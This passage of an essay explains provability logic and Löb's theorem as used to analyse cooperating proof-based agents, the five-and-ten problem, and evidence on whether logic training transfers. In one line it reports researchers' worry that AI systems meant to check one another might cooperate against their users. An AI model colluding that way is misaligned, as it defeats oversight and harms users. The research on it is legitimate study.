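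One of the ten problems was to determine what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. If both bots' proof searches were unlimited, we could use GL's chain of worlds. At world 0 every boxed statement is true, so DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. At every later world, DupocBot's test fails because CupodBot defects at world 0, and CupodBot's test fails because DupocBot cooperates at world 0. So DupocBot actually defects and CupodBot cooperates.

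This does not settle the bounded match. If DupocBot's search fails, PA can prove the failure by checking every candidate proof, since there are finitely many. If PA could also prove this within k characters, CupodBot would find the proof and defect too.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the match by swapping the two actions:

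1. Exchanging C and D everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot, and CupodBot into DupocBot.
2. It also turns any proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot into an equally long proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot.
3. These are the proofs the two programs are looking for, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect. This is impossible if the theory is sound.
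5. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever k is.

The argument uses neither Löb's theorem nor GL, but it depends on the proof system, which Duclaux and colleagues built so that line 2 holds exactly. They extended PA with two symbols for the actions and an axiom that one symbol is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Critch and colleagues had not fixed a particular system, and the swap might change the length of a proof in a system that treats the two actions differently.

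Löb's theorem refutes one of Critch and colleagues' examples. Their program DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, and they stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID looks for a proof of ¬p → q, which is equivalent to "p or q".

1. A proof of p would also give a proof of "p or q", and DIMCID would then defect. So PA proves □p → p.
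2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p.

This does not depend on the opponent's behaviour, so DIMCID defects against everyone, including CooperateBot, once its limit is large enough. Three experienced researchers missed the mistake in a paper about Löb's theorem. The full proof uses the bounded version, but someone who understood the theorem only at the concept level could have spotted the mistake, because line 1 is the premise of Löb's theorem.

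### Proving that a search failed

Löb's theorem helps with statements that would be true if they were provable. Many matches instead depend on statements that are true only because some search failed. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that a proof of such a statement can be too long for the search to find. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A successful search would make the proved statement false, so if the theory is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k characters, which makes it a length-limited version of Gödel's unprovable sentence.

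An open question is related to how much longer such proofs must be. For each number n, a theory like PA can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction with at most n characters, because there are only finitely many candidates to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof of this must have at least nᵉ characters for some fixed e above 0. Duclaux and colleagues know of no result that settles whether about n characters are enough.

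How a bounded PrudentBot behaves depends on the answer. The original PrudentBot could use PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which means proving that FairBot's search fails. Assuming consistency, as PA+1 does, does not help in the same way when the proof also has to be short. Duclaux and colleagues wrote a bounded PrudentBot, another of the ten problems, but nobody knows whether it cooperates with DupocBot or even with its own copies. In a separate set of twelve programs, they settled 69 of the 78 pairings, and the other nine depend on the same kind of question.

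Duclaux and colleagues also checked the framework in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. About 96,000 of those lines are for the bounded counterpart of the third derivability condition, □φ → □□φ. Critch had assumed that the work of checking a proof inside the system grows in proportion to the proof's length. They proved only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, but this is enough because the argument applies the condition only to proofs far shorter than k.

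They mainly worry that AI systems meant to check one another might cooperate against their users. They also extended the framework to programs with only partial information about each other. In their experiments, more information generally led to more cooperation.

Adding to these results takes deep knowledge of proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, more than of GL. The matches that are still unresolved depend on proof length, which GL cannot express.

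### Levine's open problem

Critch's theorem shows that two copies of FairBot cooperate above some limit, but doesn't give its value. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, poses this as an open problem. Suppose PA proves □P → P in k symbols. By Löb's theorem it also proves P, and Levine asks how many symbols the shortest proof of P can require, given k and the length of P.

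We can see where the overhead comes from in the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem. The proof first uses the given proof of □P → P at line 7. At line 9, PA has to verify a proof that contains it, so the overhead depends on how efficiently PA can check its own proofs. Levine wants a polynomial bound with explicit constants for a standard system, which would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". A first step would be to take two given programs, run bounded searches in a weak system, and record the smallest k at which the programs cooperate.

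Levine presents the problem as accessible to mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety. The survey is good evidence that Löb's theorem can still attract a working mathematician, but it groups logic with game theory as one of four subject areas, alongside probability, algebra and analysis. Even in the part on logic, Levine recommends logical induction for a program that must estimate, before it has a proof, what an unfamiliar opponent will do.

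### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a result related to Löb's theorem that has a much shorter proof: **if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x**. Critch presented it in the 2023 post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch explains the lemma by letting x mean "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. The lemma's premise is that the group cooperates if it verifies its own trustworthiness.

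1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by applying the first derivability condition to line 1 and then the second.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, the premise.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), by applying the first condition to line 4.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses only two facts about the box, the first condition (necessitation) and the second (distribution). Löb's proof also requires the third condition and an extra sentence ψ from the diagonal lemma. This proof doesn't require ψ because the programs' definitions refer to one another, so x is already self-referential.

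Anything the lemma proves about PA also follows from Löb's theorem. Line 4 is the premise of Löb's theorem, so anyone who has reached it could finish by citing Löb. The lemma is useful where the third condition fails or is hard to establish. It might simplify work on bounded programs, because much of the Lean code went into that condition.

Critch applies the lemma to three agents, which may each use a different extension of PA. Each agent cooperates if its own theory proves that the group is trustworthy. Together, these three rules give the lemma's premise, so all three agents cooperate. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for this argument, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

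Löb's theorem is still useful for showing that nobody can exploit such an agent. Suppose that three agents all use Peano arithmetic (PA). Let x be the statement that all three cooperate, and let □x mean that PA proves x. If PA proves □x → x, then by Löb's theorem it also proves x, so if PA is sound, all three cooperate. The theorem is needed because □x → x is also true when PA has no proof of x, so the implication alone does not guarantee cooperation.

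Payor's lemma weakens the case for learning all of GL. Someone who only wants to understand how proofs can lead to cooperation can learn two rules and a six-line proof, and skip Löb's axiom, the trees and the fixed-point theorem. But the lemma applies only when its premise is provable, so it can't be used to explain why PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. To work out what arbitrary modal agents do, one still needs GL's worlds or something equivalent.

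### Replacing proofs with probabilities

Payor's lemma may also work for agents that rely on probabilities. Löb's proof fails when □φ means "the agent gives φ a probability of at least 99%", because each use of distribution loses some certainty. Payor's proof uses distribution only at line 2, where it applies to the tautology that x implies □x → x. The agent must therefore give □x → x at least as high a probability as x, so this step loses no certainty.

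Demski proved a version of this in the 2023 post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, but wrote that he was not yet satisfied that its assumptions were reasonable. At line 5, for example, necessitation requires the agent to be at least 99% sure of a theorem just because a proof exists, even if the agent has not had time to find it.

In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Demski gives another reason to look for an alternative to Löb's theorem. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend on which theory each participant uses, which he thinks should hardly matter to an agent who is confident that both theories are sound. In May 2026, GreaterWrong's *Payor's Lemma* still described the probabilistic version as something that might work out.

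### Belief logics without Löb's theorem

One can also give agents a logic in which Löb's theorem does not hold. Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* does this by dropping the third condition for belief, that whoever believes φ also believes that they believe it. Both replacement logics keep the rule that nobody believes a contradiction. In the stronger one, an agent that believes φ cannot also believe that it doesn't know φ. In the weaker one, an agent that believes φ cannot know that it doesn't know φ.

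A model with two worlds shows that Löb's theorem fails in the stronger logic. At both worlds, the agent considers only the second world possible, and φ is false there. The agent at the second world therefore does not believe φ, so "if I believe φ, then φ" is true there. This means that the agent at the first world believes this conditional but does not believe φ, which contradicts Löb's theorem. This cannot happen in GL's trees because no point of a tree is above itself.

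Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents based on these logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Payor's lemma suggests that some would, because both logics keep necessitation and distribution. If two such agents cooperate whenever they believe that the pair is trustworthy, the lemma's premise holds and they provably cooperate. But the argument showing that Critch's agents are protected from exploitation uses Löb's theorem, so it doesn't apply here. Working on these logics requires general knowledge of modal logic but not GL, though someone who has learned GL's trees will recognise the methods.

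### Cooperation by simulation

The simplest rival approach needs no logic. Programs that run each other usually never finish, but a program that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 avoids this by sometimes acting without simulating its opponent. Oesterheld explains in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that the program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates what the opponent would do against it and copies that move.

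When two copies meet, each simulated copy also has a chance ε of stopping the chain. If ε is 1%, the chain contains about 100 programs on average. The last one cooperates, and every earlier one copies that move. But the program also cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so opponents can exploit it slightly. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who always defects gets 1 + 2ε on average, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is below ½.

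Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out in 2025 which equilibria programs of this kind can reach. According to Levine, supporters of simulation consider it more robust and easier to grasp than Löb's argument. Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes less computation, but Critch and colleagues reply that a proof search can be faster if it first tries the hypotheses that would close the loop.

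A designer who prefers simulation may still need Löb's theorem to check that their program cooperates with others. Let E be "Oesterheld's program cooperates with FairBot" and F be "FairBot cooperates with Oesterheld's program".

1. PA ⊢ □E → F, by FairBot's definition.
2. PA ⊢ F → E, because Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. PA ⊢ □E → E, from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ E, by Löb's theorem, and so FairBot cooperates too.

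PrudentBot needs a small change before it will cooperate with Oesterheld's program. It must accept opponents that defect against DefectBot with high probability, rather than requiring that they always defect against it.

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) moves further from proofs. In its model, each player chooses a number. A player's probability of cooperating rises with its own number and, to a degree set by a factor γ, with the other player's. Each player then repeatedly adjusts its number in whichever direction increases its own payoff. With the payoffs used here, players that start near the midpoint move towards cooperation if γ is above ½ and towards defection if it is below. But when a small neural network had to learn its counterpart of γ from zero, training did not reliably lead to cooperation.

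In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model read the opponent's source code and write a program in response. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first using language models this way. They criticize the proof-based approach on the grounds that no general method can verify what arbitrary programs do, and that trivial changes to a program's text can disrupt the approach. The first objection is correct, though a program with a limited proof search defects when it finds no proof. The second applies to CliqueBot, but much less to FairBot.

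These methods are closer to how people build AI today, but unlike a proof, a language model's reading of a program doesn't guarantee what the program will do. So far, proofs have provided that guarantee only for very small programs, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap remains between their programs and large neural networks.

### Who works on this

Few people produce these results. AI Alignment Forum's *Payor's Lemma* lists a handful of posts by Critch, Demski and Yudhister Kumar, including Kumar's 2023 post on the lemma in a self-referential probabilistic logic. Critch, Dennis and Russell were at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley when they published their ten problems. Four years later, Duclaux and colleagues, most of them connected with ETH Zürich, settled two of the problems for their own proof system. They also wrote the bounded PrudentBot and reduced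 a fourth problem to questions at least as hard as the one about consistency proofs. The closest earlier Lean work they found is A. M. Berns's 2026 library, which covers the original modal agents with unlimited searches. Todorov and colleagues, who used no proofs, wrote from student addresses at the University of Groningen.

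## Does studying it sharpen thinking about self-reference?

Studying provability logic might help even someone who never uses GL in their work to avoid mistakes about self-reference that other careful people make. This requires that such mistakes exist, that the logic exposes them, and that people who learned the logic in one setting notice the mistakes in another. Two puzzles about agents help with the first two conditions, and the third is a question for psychology.

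### An agent that takes the smaller note

In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss in "Embedded Agency", an agent takes exactly one of two notes, a $5 or a $10. The agent knows its own source code and the rules of its small world. If it acts on proofs, it can end up taking the $5.

Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The agent takes the $5 if PA proves S, and the $10 otherwise. This rule looks harmless because S looks false.

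1. Suppose PA proves S. Then the agent takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
2. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well. In PA's logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA ⊢ □S → S.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ S.
5. The agent therefore takes the $5.

The agent has not proved anything false. PA also proves that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10. This is compatible with S because the agent never takes the $10.

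An introductory logic course teaches the truth table for "if … then", which is enough to correct the natural mistake of reading "if it takes the $10 it gets $0" as a claim about what would happen if the agent chose differently. On that reading the claim is false, and one would expect PA not to prove it. Someone who knows the truth table may still think the outcome is open. The agent takes the $5 if PA proves S, and S is true if the agent takes the $5, so it seems that the agent could equally well prove nothing and take the $10.

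Löb's theorem rules that out. Given the rules of this world, S is equivalent to "the agent takes the $5", so the agent takes the $5 if and only if PA proves that it does. This is Henkin's sentence again, and FairBot cooperates with its own copy for the same reason. A person at the concept level can catch the mistake by recognising the theorem's premise at line 3. Knowing the liar paradox or the halting problem would help less, because those involve self-defeating sentences and programs, while S is self-supporting.

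Repairing the agent takes more skill. One well-known repair is the chicken rule, which makes the agent do anything that PA proves it won't do. Suppose the agent goes through these steps in order:

1. If PA proves that it won't take the $10, it takes the $10.
2. If PA proves that it won't take the $5, it takes the $5.
3. If PA proves S, it takes the $5.
4. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

We can use GL's chain of worlds to work out what it does.

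| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(the agent won't take the $10) | true | false | false | false |
| □(the agent won't take the $5) | true | true | false | false |
| □S | true | false | false | false |
| Note taken | $10 | $5 | $10 | $10 |

From world 2 on, no proof exists that would trigger any of the first three steps, so the agent takes the $10. Filling in this table requires a working command of provability logic. Someone who understands only the concepts could see that the original agent is broken but couldn't tell whether this one is.

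A related mistake can occur without any proofs. Suppose an agent compares its expected payoff given each action, and is already certain that it will take the $5. Its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by a probability of zero. If the designer assigns an arbitrary low value instead, the agent takes the $5 and its certainty turns out to be justified. Löb's theorem does not apply here, but someone who remembers the proof-based version has a reason to check what the agent believes about actions it won't take. Studying provability logic might sharpen thinking about self-reference in this way, although students also learn not to condition on impossible events in an ordinary probability course.

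### An agent that has proved itself sound

In the second puzzle, an AI tells its operators that they can rely on its proofs, because it has proved that everything it proves is true. Suppose it reasons in a theory T that includes PA, and found this proof in T too.

The argument offers no support, and many people would call it circular and give it little weight. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the one about its own soundness, so the operators would see the same announcement whether T was reliable or not.

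But operators who trusted the AI before the announcement should now stop. If T proves that everything it proves is true, then it proves that if "0 = 1" has a proof in T, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that 0 = 1. So if the AI is telling the truth about what it has proved, its theory is inconsistent and its proofs guarantee nothing. The informal thinker mistakes this proof of failure for weak reassurance. Concept level is enough to see the mistake, and so is a good understanding of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since a theory that proved itself sound would also prove itself consistent.

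People who half remember the theorem can make the opposite mistake and conclude that a machine can never verify anything about its own reasoning. Three cases that sound similar to the AI's announcement are harmless:

- PA can prove that a particular proof-checking program accepts exactly the sequences of formulas that follow PA's rules. This is a fact about a computation. It does not imply that whatever the program accepts is true.
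- An AI can prove in set theory that PA is sound. Its operators then have to trust set theory, which is a further assumption but not a contradictory one.
- PA can prove □φ → φ for any φ that it already proves.

A person at the concept level can sort these cases by asking what the AI proved and in which theory.

Other arguments for self-trust are harder to diagnose. One reaches the false conclusion that PA can prove itself consistent from two true premises. Any one proof uses only finitely many of PA's infinitely many axioms, and PA can prove each finite list of its own axioms consistent. Someone at the concept level knows that the conclusion must be wrong, because it contradicts Gödel, but may not find the faulty step, which goes from "for each list, PA proves that the list is consistent" to "PA proves that every list is consistent". PA has a separate proof for each list, and the proofs don't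 combine into one. Finding this error takes practice at keeping track of what is inside the box and what is outside it, which comes with working command. The Löbian obstacle, described earlier, requires the same care, because proposed repairs often differ only in where a quantifier stands.

So these mistakes do occur, and a conceptual understanding is enough to catch most of them. But both examples are favourable ones, because they concern agents that act on proofs, and researchers chose to study such agents partly because Löb's theorem has definite implications for them.

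### What researchers advise

The advice in MIRI's 2019 notice comes from Garrabrant's post *Fixed Point Exercises*. Garrabrant gives two answers to people who ask what mathematics to study for agent foundations. The first is that Garrabrant found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later classes much less so. The second is to learn enough to understand all fixed point theorems. Garrabrant considers the two answers very similar because these theorems come from all over mathematics. The post introduces a series of exercises that Garrabrant says have no direct connection to AI safety but are good preparation for thinking about agent foundations.

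The fixed point theorem that matters for both puzzles is Gödel's diagonal lemma, which students learn in a first course on incompleteness. Taken literally, "all fixed point theorems" also includes de Jongh and Sambin's theorem about modal formulas, which is part of a working command of provability logic. On either answer, a student would learn the diagonal lemma and Löb's theorem and then probably move on to another subject.

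Wentworth also favours breadth. His *Study Guide*, from 2021, argues that the first one or two exposures to a subject teach a student its questions and tools, and that further study brings less and less. On this view, someone working on a problem nobody understands needs many ideas from other fields, each learned well enough to recognise where it might apply. The guide covers much mathematics, science and economics, but includes no course in mathematical logic. For self-reference it recommends Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular book on Gödel's theorem and related ideas. Wentworth knows of no substitute for it, and promises readers much better conceptual foundations for thinking about self-reflection and agency.

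One commenter thought logic deserved more attention and recommended a serious course on Gödel's work. The commenter's university had offered two semesters, one on formal proof systems and a more rigorous one on computability and Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Wentworth replied that the core concepts are definitely important, but that proving everything carefully is extremely tedious and adds little value.

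That matches the two puzzles fairly well. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* is mainly about Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. A reader could finish it with a good sense of why theories cannot prove their own consistency, and so know not to trust the AI that claims to have proved itself sound. But the five-and-ten problem depends on a sentence equivalent to its own provability, and to understand that, the reader also needs Löb's theorem.

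Another commenter on the guide advised students to study one or a few fairly small topics in extreme depth, because past a certain point the whole subject starts to look different. The commenter gave the example of formal language theory, which classifies sets of strings by how powerful a machine must be to recognise them. Someone who knows it deeply can look at a file format and estimate how easily an attacker could exploit the programs that read it. If the format is complex enough, a program that reads it is in effect running the file as a program. The commenter also said that long experience with Coq, a language for computer-checked proofs, had made axioms seem less mysterious and more like something to experiment with. The commenter warned that people who only look at the basics are unlikely to have these changes in perspective and may learn to ignore details.

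Provability logic would suit this advice, since it is a small subject with a few central theorems. But the commenter recommended studying some subject in depth, and a student could equally well choose computability, type theory or probability. Still, the argument suggests that a student who already enjoys GL loses less by studying it in depth than Wentworth's advice implies.

A similar exchange took place under the forum post *Is epistemic logic useful for agent foundations?*, where a student was deciding whether to attend a summer school. Epistemic logic is the modal logic of knowledge and belief. The student noted that MIRI's work relied heavily on concepts from logic, but that epistemic logic was mostly non-probabilistic and did not seem to appear in MIRI's papers. One reply compared a valuable but neglected tool to an arbitrage opportunity, but warned that others might not see the merit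 of work done with it. Another commenter had taken courses in epistemic logic and found them handy for studying how agents communicate, since an agent that knows what another knows can avoid sending it redundant messages.

The same person told a story about a logician who had turned to AI. After decades of work on undecidable problems, the logician claimed to be able to tell almost at once which theories would work for artificial general intelligence. This is the most sweeping claim in either discussion about the depth of insight such work gives, but it is also the weakest evidence, because the logician named no theory that anyone could check.

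All this advice comes from people looking back on their own education. They can say which ideas they use, but not how they would think without them. Wentworth acknowledges that his guide largely reflects his own path, and that researchers' recommendations differ wildly depending on the paths they took. About four years after the guide came out, one reader reported having studied this material. The reader found the applied mathematics very useful for modelling the world, but said it remained to be seen whether it helped to improve the world.

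### Studies of students

Psychologists have tried to measure whether training in logic or mathematics improves reasoning elsewhere. They mostly test reasoning about conditionals, statements of the form "if p then q". This is relevant to self-reference because the five-and-ten problem depends on a conditional whose first part is false.

A common test is Peter Wason's selection task. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) describes a version with four cards that show A, B, 4 and 7, each with a letter on the front and a number on the back. The task is to say which cards one must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel on its front has an even number on its back. Few people give the right answer, which is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

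In 1986, Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver tested whether teaching logic helps with this task. Lehman and colleagues report that neither an intensive training session on conditionals nor a whole course in logic improved performance. Brief instruction in how obligations work did improve it, especially on problems people could interpret as being about obligations. Other experiments had found that only about 20% of people solved the original card problem, but about 60% solved a problem with the same structure that involved meeting a precondition before taking an action.

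Nisbett concludes in *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* that a course in formal logic does not improve undergraduates' ability to solve everyday problems involving conditionals. Two years of graduate study in philosophy doesn't help with conditionals either, although it helps with some syllogisms and with finding damaging counterarguments. By contrast, less than an hour of teaching about the law of large numbers changes how people reason about everyday events, and the effect lasts at least several weeks. Nisbett's explanation is that people already have a rough intuitive grasp of statistics that teaching can improve, while the less intuitive parts of logic are too artificial to connect with anything.

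If that is right, it counts against studying Löb's theorem to sharpen one's thinking, because the theorem is very counterintuitive. But the main evidence about logic courses is open to dispute. In *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, Attridge and Inglis (2013) report that the 1986 study found no significant gain on four selection tasks after 40 hours of training. They add that the results are hard to interpret because the problems had varying contexts, and that other researchers doubt whether the selection task measures conditional reasoning.

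They used a more direct test, with 32 abstract questions about what follows from a conditional. Students in England aged about 16 took it at the start and end of a school year. Of those who took it both times, 44 were studying advanced mathematics and 38 were studying English literature without mathematics. The mathematics course contained no logic or proofs, and only one of 929 questions set in its exams over three years contained an explicit "if … then" sentence.

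The literature students' answers did not change significantly. Given "if p then q", the mathematics students became less likely to make two common errors, inferring "not q" from "not p" and inferring p from q. But they also became less likely to accept the valid inference from "not q" to "not p". Attridge and Inglis conclude that the mathematics students had moved mainly towards treating a conditional as irrelevant when its first part is false. The change on that measure was 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 for the logicians' reading. Changes in general reasoning scores did not explain this shift.

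This change is in the wrong direction for the five-and-ten problem, because "if it takes the $10 it gets $0" counts as true in PA when the agent takes the $5. Someone who regards the conditional as irrelevant in that case is likely to miss that the agent can prove it and act on it. School mathematics can therefore change how people reason without preparing them for this mistake. The students had chosen their subjects, so the study does not show that everyone would change in the same way.

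Two studies of logic courses are more encouraging. Stenning (1995), in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, compared undergraduate courses that used a graphical computer program with courses that taught the traditional manipulation of formulas. Students' skills transferred significantly to a range of verbal reasoning problems, and the best teaching method depended partly on the student's aptitudes. Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis (2016), in *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?*, tested students taking a formal logic course, using a better measure than the selection task. Students who had studied logic before improved significantly, but the rest did not improve.

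The 2016 result doesn't fit well with the advice to take only the first course in everything. Logic may start to change how people reason only after a second exposure. The students who come back for more logic may also be the ones most able to benefit from it.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between people with more and less training. In *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, Cresswell and Speelman (2020) gave 11 reasoning problems to 197 people at an Australian university. The participants ranged from first-year students who took mathematics only because it was required to research mathematicians. The card problem was solved by 5% of the students with the weakest mathematics, 39% of second-year advanced students and 37% of the 30 academics. Across all 11 problems, the academics had no statistically significant advantage over the advanced first-year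 students.

This pattern resembles Garrabrant's impression that early courses help and later ones help much less. But Cresswell and Speelman compared different people at a single time, so those who were already good at such puzzles may have been more likely to continue with mathematics. The problems were also elementary, and advanced training might help only on harder ones. Even so, most of the academics, who had PhDs in the mathematical sciences, failed a problem that requires only the truth table for "if … then".

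The same question about cause applies to philosophy. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) found that philosophers are on average more reflective, more open-minded and better at logical reasoning than other people, but found no evidence at that time that studying philosophy was the reason.

### What kind of training carries over

The studies that do find benefits suggest that people improve at what they practise. Lehman and colleagues compared first-year and third-year graduate students in four subjects at the University of Michigan, and later retested the first-years in their third year. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved statistical reasoning and the ability to spot flaws in a study's method. Psychology, medicine and law all improved reasoning about conditionals, although none of them mainly teaches formal logic. Chemistry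 improved none of these. The researchers think this is because lawyers constantly deal with permissions and obligations, and psychologists and doctors with uncertain causes, while chemists mostly deal with causes that always produce their effects.

Knowing examples also seems to help. In four studies of adults, *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) found that people who knew more examples from algebra reasoned better about algebraic conditionals, even after accounting for their general knowledge of algebra. Training designed to teach people more examples improved their reasoning, but this was also tested within algebra. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* describes the evidence on training people to avoid bias as contradictory, but cites many cases where teaching a basic concept helped. In one case, briefly explaining a common error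 reduced it.

These findings suggest that a student who studies Löb's theorem in order to notice mistakes could collect cases where it applies, such as FairBot, the five-and-ten problem and the AI that vouches for itself, and similar-looking cases where it does not, such as the verified proof checker. Wentworth recommends a similar approach for every subject. He suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new idea on one of them, because most courses give students little practice in applying an idea from one field in another. Learning the completeness proof for GL would not provide that practice.

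None of these studies taught Löb's theorem or tested reasoning about self-reference, and the students in them differ from researchers in relevant ways. Undergraduates in a logic course may have little interest in it, and the psychologists then tested them on short puzzles about unfamiliar topics. Researchers choose their subject, work on it for years, and can spend weeks on a problem, which is often similar to the ones they trained on. Colleagues also check their results. The students' failure to transfer what they learned doesn't show that a researcher would gain nothing, but it does mean we shouldn't assume a gain, the way people did for centuries with Latin and geometry.

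The closest thing to a test on experts is Critch's informal survey about two FairBots with limited searches. General mathematical ability clearly did not keep the mathematicians and computer scientists who took part from making a mistake about self-reference. But Critch had no comparison group trained in provability logic, and even someone who knew the usual form of Löb's theorem would have needed the bounded version to justify the right answer. Experts in the logic itself can also make such mistakes, as Critch, Dennis and Russell did about DIMCID.

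## Is it a sunk cost for someone entering the field now?

A sunk cost is time or money that has been spent and cannot be recovered, such as a year that a researcher spent on provability logic in 2014. A newcomer hasn't spent that time, so they have no sunk cost. They face an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same hours. Other people's sunk costs can still distort the advice that newcomers get.

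### Whose advice to trust

People can't recover a sunk cost, so it shouldn't affect their decisions, but it often does. A researcher trained in logic might favour problems, or recommend courses, that make their training look worthwhile.

Continuing to use the logic isn't necessarily a sign of this bias. A researcher who has already spent the year learning GL can use it with almost no extra effort, so it can be sensible for them to use it on a problem where a newcomer should use something else. The tools that experienced people use are therefore weak evidence about which tools a newcomer should learn.

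Old reading lists survive for a similar reason. Leaving a list online is easier than revising it. MIRI's research guide, for example, stayed up for years after MIRI began warning readers that it was out of date. People who followed such a list, found little use for it and left the field are also unlikely to write guides themselves.

Demski knows Löb-style arguments well and has published on them, but he wrote in the comments on his 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators* that he has lost interest in using them for tiling. His remark deserves more weight than the same remark from someone who never learned the logic, because it goes against his own past work and because an outsider might not notice the cases where the logic would have helped. His enthusiasm for logical induction deserves a little more caution, because his current research depends on it. The same goes for any mentor who recommends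 the mathematics of their own programme.

### What each depth costs

Oxford's master's-level course *C1.2 Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives a fair idea of how long it takes to learn provability logic well enough to use it. The course had 16 lectures in 2025–26 and presupposed an earlier course on first-order logic. It starts with Gödel numbering and the diagonal lemma, goes on to the two incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem, and reaches GL and its fixed-point theorem near the end. If each lecture takes an hour and requires three to five hours of reading and problems, the course takes about 65 to 95 hours. A student who hasn't studied first-order logic might need as many hours again to learn it.

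Most of those hours go to incompleteness and computability rather than GL. Both subjects are useful well beyond provability logic, for example for studying algorithmic information theory. But someone who only wants to compute what modal agents do can assume the three derivability conditions without proof and skip most of the arithmetic. They need the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem, GL's trees and a lot of practice.

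The standard textbook is George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* (1993). MIRI's guide assigned its first five chapters, which introduce GL, explain how the box works in arithmetic, and prove that GL matches its tree models. The optional chapters, which include the fixed-point theorem (chapter 8) and Solovay's theorem (chapter 9), bring a reader close to a specialist's level. Contributing to the subject also requires reading the research literature.

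| Depth | One way to reach it | Rough estimate of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Concept level | A short explanation of Löb's theorem, then examples where it does and doesn't apply | 5–10 |
| Working command, without the arithmetic | The proof of Löb's theorem, GL's trees, and practice with modal agents | 30–50 |
| Working command, with the arithmetic | The Oxford course, after a first course in logic | 65–95 |
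| Specialist depth | The first nine chapters of Boolos, then research papers | 500 or more |

These estimates assume someone who is used to proofs, and the choice of book also matters. Soares's *Book Review*, written before he produced MIRI's guide, covers *Computability and Logic*, a textbook by Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had recommended it to Soares for learning provability logic. Soares called it a wonderful book but wrote that he "didn't find it very useful".

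He already knew the material on computability, and the logic was easier than what he had been reading. He praised the chapters leading up to Löb's theorem in chapter 18 and thought a reader who got that far would not find the theorem difficult. He had picked up the book for its later chapter on provability logic, but that chapter disappointed him. It felt rushed and mostly listed proofs and results, and he warned others not to buy the book for it.

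The review describes the experience of one reader who had little left to learn from the book, so it doesn't show that a beginner would gain little. In the comments, a sixteen-year-old asked whether secondary-school mathematics would be enough, and Soares answered "Definitely". Another commenter had followed the first chapter of a borrowed copy but couldn't do the first exercise and quickly gave up. That commenter would need to practice proofs first, and would need far more than 95 hours.

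### What programmes ask of applicants

Programmes that take newcomers mostly look for general mathematical ability rather than knowledge of provability logic, which makes the time spent learning it harder to justify.

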